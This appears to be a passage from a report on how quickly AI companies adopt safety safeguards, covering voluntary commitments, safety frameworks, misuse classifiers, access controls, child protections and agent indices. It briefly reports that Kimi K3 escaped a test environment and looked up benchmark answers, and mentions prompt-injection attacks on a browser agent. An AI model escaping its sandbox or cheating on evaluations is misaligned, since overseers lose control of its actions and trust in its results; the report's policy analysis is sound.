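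These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with excellent security scores zero for it if it discloses nothing, even though security is the area where secrecy is easiest to justify. Wang and colleagues were generous in other ways, giving credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models.

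The commitments had no deadlines, so we can't calculate an adoption lag from the study. It shows only that, about fifteen months or more after most of the companies signed, outsiders could confirm about half of what they had promised. Few of the indicators concern monitoring, access control or evaluation. One that does is whether red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it. Some companies could also argue that the commitments didn't apply to them, since the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

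Several people quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* defended the commitments as a good first step, quicker and more flexible than legislation. They may be right, but vaguely worded promises are hard to check. The two scorers disagreed on a quarter of the combinations, largely because the wording was ambiguous.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

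The next large set of promises did have a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to publish their own safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within nine months. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks.

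The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve policies, including a draft from xAI. Eleven of the twenty signatories therefore had a finished framework a few weeks after the deadline. That count slightly overstates what companies did after signing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks by then, so the other thirteen original signatories are a better test of whether companies followed through.

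| What the thirteen had published by March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| A finished framework | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A draft | xAI |
| A related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Almost nothing changed after March 2025. METR's December 2025 edition lists the same twelve companies, and only xAI had turned a draft into a finished document. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

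The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that the number of frameworks had doubled. Most of the increase came in the weeks around the Paris summit. A forecaster who extended the trend from those weeks would have expected far more than twelve frameworks by December.

The Seoul signatories had nothing like the yearly progress reports and outside tests that backed the carmakers' braking pledge. This may be partly why eight of the twenty never published a framework that METR counts.

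The companies that kept their Seoul commitments were mostly the ones that did well on the White House commitments. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had a safety framework by the deadline, compared with three of the other ten original signatories. Membership is probably a sign of a large safety staff and a lot of government attention, rather than a cause of good behaviour. A forecaster should still give a promise from a member such as Microsoft better odds than the same promise from a small developer.

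The Brier score shows how much a forecaster would have lost by trusting the promises. Suppose the forecaster had given each of the thirteen companies a 95% chance of publishing a finished framework on time. Six did, so the average score is

(6 × 0.05² + 7 × 0.95²) / 13 ≈ 0.49

A forecast of 50% for every company would have scored 0.25, which is much better. If the draft and the two related documents also count as successes, the trusting forecaster scores 0.28, which is still slightly worse.

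The signatories did worse when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard and judged them on everything they had promised, including the contents of the framework. According to a press release printed in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most companies failed at least one part, including Meta, which had published on time. Reviewers can disagree even about whether a framework exists. Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff credited Z.ai with a published framework in late 2025, while METR found none, and FLI's 2026 edition matches METR's finding.

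Mistral generally argues that open models are an advantage for safety because outsiders can inspect and adapt them, and that regulators should focus on finished products rather than the underlying models. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, made the second argument publicly in 2023 during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. That argument is a reasonable one about who should install a filter, but it does not explain the missing framework, since Meta published a framework while it was releasing open-weight models. A framework is arguably more important for such models because the developer's last chance to act on a bad test result is before release.

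### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company may publish a framework and still promise very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve published frameworks. They gave each framework 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Merely mentioning a practice earned 10%. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

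Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. At least one AI company has already put each of those practices in writing, so much of the gap between 18% and 54% is a matter of choice.

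These percentages are measured against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, whose practices took industries like aviation decades to develop. A company also earns credit for describing a process, even a poor one, so it could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.

The detailed results are more useful for forecasting than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. The companies did much worse on checking whether their safeguards still work after release, where the best score was 43% and six scored 10% or less. Ten scored 10% or less on letting outsiders repeat their safeguard tests. Someone who reads the frameworks can often learn who will decide whether to release a model, but seldom which safeguards will be running a year later.

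METR compares frameworks by whether an element is present at all, and its results look more favourable. In the December 2025 edition of the comparison, all twelve frameworks describe measures to prevent misuse of released models, and nine describe conditions under which the company would halt a release. METR's and SaferAI's findings can both be true, because many of the halting conditions that METR counts use the discretionary language that SaferAI marks down.

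A company can also carry out its whole framework without doing much. In FLI's late-2025 survey, xAI said it had put most of its framework into practice. SaferAI had given that framework 5% for its treatment of risks, the lowest of the twelve. In July 2025, xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### Five promises with dates

Few companies publicly set a date for a specific safeguard. The table lists five promises whose outcomes outsiders can at least partly see. The first is about research and the third is about copyright, so those two are evidence of how companies treat their own deadlines, not of how fast safeguards arrive.

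| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning very capable AI | Over four years | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to that share |
| Google, July 2023: publish a report with every significant new model | At release | For Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, the model card came about three weeks late |
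| OpenAI, May 2024: launch Media Manager, a tool to let content owners control the use of their work in training | By 2025 | Not available at the start of 2025 |
| xAI, February 2025: replace its draft safety framework with a final one | 10 May 2025 | Published on 20 August 2025, 102 days late |
| OpenAI, early September 2025: add parental controls to ChatGPT | Within a month | Launched on 29 September 2025 |

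Only the last promise was clearly kept on time. It was also the only one about a product safeguard, and it had the shortest deadline. OpenAI made it a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, and by then the feature was probably close to finished. A promise for next month mostly reflects what engineers have already built, but budgets, staff and priorities may all change before a promise for next year comes due.

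Two of the other outcomes are debatable. Google told reporters that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Under that interpretation, Google could be said to have kept its promise, even though the public was already using the model. OpenAI's computing pledge formally runs until July 2027, and the company never published how much computing power it had secured in 2023, so nobody outside OpenAI could calculate 20% of it.

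This section uses well-known cases that have a date, a public text and a visible outcome. Choosing well-known cases biases the tally towards failure, because journalists write about missed deadlines and rarely about met ones. However, companies choose which promises to date and are more likely to name a date they expect to meet, which biases the tally towards success. Five cases, with one success, are too few and too selectively chosen to provide a base rate. The Seoul result, six out of thirteen, is a better starting point because it includes every company that made the same promise.

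### The AI Safety Index

Since 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded AI companies on their safety practices. Its staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then gives each company a letter grade in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms, and FLI averages the results.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Highest grade |
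|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 | 42 | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | C+ |

In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta rose to a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

FLI's highest grades don't show that the industry has stood still since mid-2025, because FLI has changed what it measures. The 2026 edition adds two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Reviewers criticised xAI for incidents in which people used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Some of that fall reflects worse conduct, and some may come from the new incident indicator, under which the panel considers such conduct.

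The panel has changed slightly, and each member decides how to weight the indicators within an area. Members also judge companies that operate under very different laws. Z.ai rose from an F to a D between the two 2025 editions, and the Future of Life Institute attributes its current grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's leadership on safety.

Some indicators have little to do with safeguards, such as whether a company answered FLI's questionnaire or endorsed an FLI-organised statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the questionnaire for the first time. A company could also raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without changing its products.

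Rounding also adds noise to the grades. FLI appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3) although it is closer to a B− (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is therefore a C in the table of grades, although the text calls it a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in December 2025, so it may have dropped to a C over a few hundredths of a point.

To find a trend, a forecaster would do better to compare the evidence on a few unchanged indicators, for companies that appear in every edition, than to use the overall grades. FLI prints the evidence for each indicator, and 35 of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition come from the previous one. The evidence is still mostly what companies choose to disclose, and FLI says it cannot independently verify their claims.

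### Weakened pledges

The 2026 edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had promised since September 2023 to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3 of its framework, published in February 2026, commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. One of FLI's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

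The pause pledges give a first, very rough estimate of how quickly safety controls are removed, which car records could not provide. Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months, and OpenAI's original framework lasted 16 months before the company replaced it. But these were written promises, and a company may be slower to switch off a working filter than to edit a document.

Smaller changes to safety frameworks are easier to miss. SaferAI's researchers compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released between the two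 versions, had already exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework defined one danger level partly as AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which is much harder to check. It also allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds only marginal risk compared with competitors' models. But the revision also added harmful manipulation and misalignment to the risks the framework covers.

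Clauses about competitors could weaken standards across the industry even if every company follows its own rules. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. The fifth model is then 61% riskier than the riskiest model at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although each company added only a marginal amount.

Developers have a serious argument for these clauses. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the rivals will still build the dangerous models, and the careful company will lose its influence over how they are built. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors use weaker safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support.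 All three said that other leading developers, including those in China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

There is also a good argument for revising frameworks as knowledge grows. Companies wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers. Some of the original thresholds were probably in the wrong place, and holding a company to a bad threshold would not make anyone safer. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches could change, provided they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping its pause pledge, but SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons.

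Frequent revision makes promises harder to use in forecasting. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework. The first lasted thirteen months, but the company published four versions between February and May 2026. A question such as "Will Anthropic comply with its framework in 2027?" could resolve as yes simply because Anthropic had rewritten the framework. The question has to specify a version or, better, describe the safeguard itself.

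Pause pledges are particularly hard to score because they apply only if a certain danger appears. If it never does, or if the company rewrites the pledge first, nobody learns whether the company would have paused. A pledge's wording also may not predict behaviour very well. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral pledge, but it also kept its Mythos model from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. In June it released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. A forecaster who relied only on the weaker framework might have expected Anthropic to release Mythos straight away.

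## Dated histories of particular safeguards

Outsiders can use dated documents to trace a few safeguards from a published idea to a working product. The best documented are classifiers that screen chatbot conversations for help with biological weapons, because several developers announced them within a few months of each other.

### Classifiers against biological weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's version of the method. The developer writes rules in ordinary language about what content to allow and forbid. A language model turns the rules into practice conversations, which are used to train smaller models to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. One of these models checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway. The system raised the cost of running the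 chatbot by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which Sharma and colleagues considered practical for a commercial product.

Anthropic switched the classifiers on about four months later, on 22 May 2025, with its Claude Opus 4 model (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic's framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold of ability, or when the company can no longer show that the model is well below it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare the stronger safeguards even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

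Those four months cover only the last part of the work. Sharma and colleagues did their research to meet commitments in Anthropic's September 2023 framework, so it took twenty months to get from commitment to product. Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under its older, weaker standard, so coverage was partial.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from 16 April 2025, describes a monitor that OpenAI was running for biological and chemical risk, which could block the models' answers. OpenAI had judged both models to be below its High threshold, so its framework did not require the monitor.

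| Date | Developer and product | What the developer reported | Days after Anthropic's switch-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | A blocking monitor, on models below the High threshold | −36 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Classifiers, as a precaution | 0 |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | The safeguards for a High model, as a precaution | 56 |
| 1 August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Extra safeguards, including usage monitoring, as a precaution | 71 |
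| 17 November 2025 | xAI, Grok 4.1 | Filters on requests about biological and chemical weapons | 179 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Layered safeguards, after tests pointed to "high risk" | 321 |

These dates do not measure how strong each safeguard is. That strength varies between models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High capability for biological risk, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The safeguards included refusals and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*.

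Google DeepMind's evidence was also inconclusive. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached an early-warning level for weapons-related knowledge, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the dangerous level. The company's first safety framework dates from May 2024, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so these safeguards arrived fourteen to fifteen months after the policy behind them.

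Three companies announced stronger safeguards within 71 days, and a shared cause explains this timing better than imitation (q in the Bass model). Their models were improving at a similar pace, and all three had put similar thresholds in their frameworks a year or more earlier. OpenAI's monitor was also running before Anthropic's, and OpenAI had already written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Imitation may still have influenced the decision to treat a borderline model as dangerous, since none of the three had a clear test result.

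The companies' warnings were good forecasts. OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning came 92 days before it first treated a product as High. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) repeated the warning on 18 June, nine weeks after o3, and reported that the monitors now covered all product surfaces with frontier models. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 3.7, it also said that it might soon need stronger protections. Two cases are limited evidence, but a developer's statement about its own next model deserves more weight than a promise about the more distant future.

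xAI is harder to date. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) described "heightened safeguards" for prompts that could lead to large-scale violence. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports input filters on the developer interface in September, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) names biological and chemical weapons among the subjects they reject. The filters may have covered those subjects earlier, so 179 days is an upper limit. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) still listed real-time safety monitoring as something to explore. If a forecasting question required that kind of monitoring, and not just a filter on incoming requests, xAI's lag would be at least 320 days.

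Meta's date probably reflects its choice of products. Its earlier flagship models were open-weight, so it could not monitor downloaded copies. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological abilities before safeguards as likely "high risk". For the next version, Meta could not rule out the same rating in cybersecurity (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

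Later classifiers need much less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the compute use and refusals of Anthropic's 2025 system had made it less practical to deploy, a less favourable view than Sharma and colleagues had taken a year earlier. In the new system, a lightweight check screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The new system flags 0.05% of traffic, whereas the old one refused 0.38%.

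The new system costs one fortieth as much as an intermediate version, which itself cost about half as much again as the 2025 design. If the original overhead of 23.7% is a fair starting point, the new overhead is roughly

23.7% × 1.5 / 40 ≈ 0.9%

A cost that low is a weak reason to leave smaller models uncovered, but the paper does not give an adoption date. Cunningham and colleagues measured the flag rate by running the system on live traffic without blocking anyone.

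### Identity checks and vetted users

In April 2025, the same month it reported the monitor on o3, OpenAI began asking some organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models through the developer interface. It said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Identity checks also make it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its answers, so AI companies can have commercial reasons to adopt them.

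OpenAI introduced vetted access for biologists in stages. In June 2025 it said it was working on ways to give vetted institutions its most helpful models, without the caution it applies to the general public. It announced a special programme for selected life-science customers with GPT-5 that August. GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research, followed in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers who work on defences such as early detection of outbreaks. The Miami Herald dates that programme to 29 May 2026. The lag from the June plan is therefore about seven weeks or 345 days, depending on whether the small programme for selected customers counts.

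OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Most customers could use the model for ordinary programming, while security professionals who verified their identity could use it for riskier work.

Anthropic restricted Mythos much more tightly. On 7 April 2026 it announced a preview of the model and gave access only to a group of large technology and security companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. No law required the restriction, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes it as voluntary withholding.

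A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for vetted defenders. The announcement may have affected the release date, but it cannot be the reason OpenAI set up its vetting programme, which had already been running for two months.

The general public got Fable 5 about two months after the Mythos announcement. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was also an access control, and it applied to products already on the market.

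An open-weight model with the same abilities would end the adaptation buffer for Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that lag holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos between August and November 2026, counting from the Mythos announcement.

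In July, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through a simulated attack on a computer network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot's next model, however, was only three months away.

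### Removing dangerous material from training data

Open-weight models need a safeguard that stays in the downloaded copies, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Its adoption date is the release date of the first model trained this way.

The main public research on filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data dates from August 2025. The ML Safety Newsletter describes two projects that did this for small models, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Anthropic. In the first, filtered models with up to 6.9 billion parameters did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests and were harder to retrain for harmful purposes. This resistance matters because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Filtering does not help when an attacker supplies the missing information while using the model.

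Products used such filters before these papers appeared. OpenAI's April 2025 system card lists the removal of weapons-related content from training data among its safeguards. OpenAI also reused filters from an older model, GPT-4o, for the gpt-oss open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's lag is therefore negative when measured from the August papers.

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported on 23 October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the new model's training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that hacking ability had grown with further training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. The company traced the ability to security-related text in the general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for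 succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, but the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The doubling might matter to someone who needs one particular attack to work, but someone with many possible targets would hardly notice it.

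Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own count, the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have outscored. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

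The cuts do not seem to have made the model much worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although Moonshot did not publish the programming score of the version without cuts. A small loss should make the practice easier for other developers to copy.

The reason for the change is unclear. Forkast dates the government assessment of K3 to 23 July 2026 and the release of its weights to 27 July. In August K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the cuts to growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. The new model came out 92 days after the assessment, which was enough time to redo some of the training but not to train a model of that size from scratch. Moonshot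 may have planned the cuts before any of this happened.

### Chatbots and children

Safeguards for children, by contrast, followed lawsuits and news reports. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. A similar lawsuit against OpenAI followed in August 2025, before the company introduced parental controls. That same month, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

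| Company and starting event | Early response | Stronger response |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Separate model for under-18s, announced 12 December 2024 (51 days) | No open-ended chat for under-18s, from 25 November 2025 (399 days) |
| OpenAI: lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 (34 days) | Age prediction in ChatGPT, from 20 January 2026 (147 days) |
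| Meta: Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | New limits on chats with teenagers, announced 29 August 2025 (15 days) | Suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters, announced 23 January 2026 (162 days) |

Both of Meta's dates are announcement dates, so adoption took somewhat longer than those dates indicate. Age prediction uses a person's account and behaviour to estimate whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if so. OpenAI lets adults prove their age if the system misjudges them. OpenAI introduced age prediction later in the European Union than elsewhere, so coverage on 20 January was incomplete.

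All three companies responded within two months, but the stronger measures took between five and thirteen months. Early responses tend to be changes a company can make with what it already has, such as new instructions for the model or a settings page for parents. A company that blocks teenagers from a popular feature loses users and needs a way to tell who is a teenager.

The companies reacted more to their own troubles than to one another's. On 25 March 2025, Character.AI began sending parents weekly summaries of their children's activity. OpenAI launched its parental controls 188 days later, on 29 September 2025. That was only 34 days after the lawsuit against OpenAI, and 34 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

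Later steps have several possible causes. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including these three and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On 13 October California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. On 28 October two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company must have been preparing the ban before the bill appeared, but it may well have expected such a law.

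### Grok's image tool

In late December 2025 xAI made it easy to edit photographs with Grok on the social network X, and users soon produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

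These limits came within about three weeks of the new tool's launch, faster than any of the stronger measures for children in the table, but they were incomplete. The 9 January restriction applied to Grok's account on X, and people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. After the second announcement, Reuters journalists still obtained sexualised images in tests.

xAI already had a relevant filter on another product. Its November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 lists child sexual abuse material among the subjects that its input filters reject. That card describes a language model, and the scandal six weeks later involved the image tool. A forecaster who had recorded "xAI filters requests for child abuse material" as a yes would have missed the route that caused the harm.

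### How the triggers compare

Of the safeguards covered here, only those triggered by developers' own thresholds were reliably in place before the public could use a newly dangerous model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had theirs running on the day of release, fourteen to twenty months after the first version of the company's framework. Companies without products near a threshold did not have this reason to hurry.

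Companies responded to harmful incidents within weeks, but often after years without change. At least at first, only the company involved responded. The evidence that companies copy their rivals is weaker than the dates suggest, because OpenAI had a working monitor before Anthropic switched on its safeguard, and a vetting programme before Mythos. The effect of government action is the hardest to separate from that of other triggers. The June 2026 directive clearly restricted access by itself, but California's law and the federal inquiry came when lawsuits were already putting pressure on companies.

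Forecasters should therefore watch different signs for different safeguards. A developer's test results and its warnings about its next model are the best signs for protections against weapons, while court filings and news investigations are more useful for protections against harm to individual customers.

### Safeguards that never shipped

All of these histories start from a safeguard that reached a product and work backwards, so they cannot show how often safeguards fail to ship. Suppose developers begin work on twenty safeguards, of which five ship after an average of four months and fifteen are still unfinished after two years. Public announcements would show an average lag of four months, but a forecaster estimating the chance that the next safeguard ships within two years should start from 25%, because only five of the twenty did.

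Anthropic's classifiers could have been among the fifteen. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first tested with outside attackers refused far more harmless questions than later versions. If they had not fixed that, Anthropic might have shelved the system, and outsiders would know of it only from a research paper, if at all. The line about real-time monitoring in xAI's April 2026 model card is a rare public record of a safeguard that a company has considered but not adopted.

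The starting dates are selective too, since a company may publish its research only when the product is nearly ready. Researchers could get a fairer sample by taking every safeguard proposed in the papers and frameworks of a single year, such as 2023, and checking what became of each. Some would still be impossible to classify, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has quietly dropped a safeguard or is running it in secret.

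## Inventories of AI products and surveys of the firms that use them

Only a few developers publish enough for outsiders to tell when they added their safeguards, and many AI products come from other companies. For example, a sales platform may offer an agent that runs on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's system card may not cover that combination. Several research groups now collect information on this wider market, mostly by recording what companies disclose.

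### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates found using language models. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, pursue broad goals, change things outside the chat window and handle vague instructions. It also had to be general-purpose and usable without programming skills. The product or its developer had to be prominent, for example by having 10,000 Google searches, a valuation of a billion dollars or a signature on the Seoul commitments. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for work such as customer support.

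The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with the companies. They did not test the agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries (56%) in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact.

| What the researchers could document | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Guardrails of some kind | 21 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
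| A reward or reporting scheme for security flaws | 18 |
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results on ability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although the count in one of the paper's case studies is two. All three agents with documented outside testing come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers found no information about such testing for another 23 agents.

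Disclosure was worst for the business platforms, with 66% of safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Browser agents are also among the most autonomous. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, doesn't ask for approval once the user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet, and in 2025 security researchers reported several ways to attack it through prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, so the empty entries don't mean it ignored the problem.

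The researchers wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent. Developers have published internal safety results for five of the 30 agents, so the share tested internally could be anywhere from 17% to nearly 100%. If half of the tested agents have published results, the true share is a third. The researchers tried to narrow this range by giving companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and substantive comments covered only four of the 30 agents.

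A company's silence is still some evidence that it has no reassuring test results, because publishing such results can attract customers. This argument is weaker for defences against attackers, because a detailed description may help someone get around them.

The inventory also leaves out some safeguards because it records only features of the agent itself, not of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a sales agent may benefit from a model developer's classifier against biological weapons even if the agent's documentation doesn't mention it. That classifier won't stop the agent from deleting a customer's records, though, and business platforms often leave protection against such mistakes to the customer.

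The 30 agents are not typical of the market. One website lists more than 600, and companies too small to qualify for the index probably publish even less. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found little information about safety, but the two editions don't yet provide a usable trend because the second has different selection rules and fields. Researchers could measure change more reliably by returning to the same 30 products every year.

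### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

There is a longer series for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
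| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

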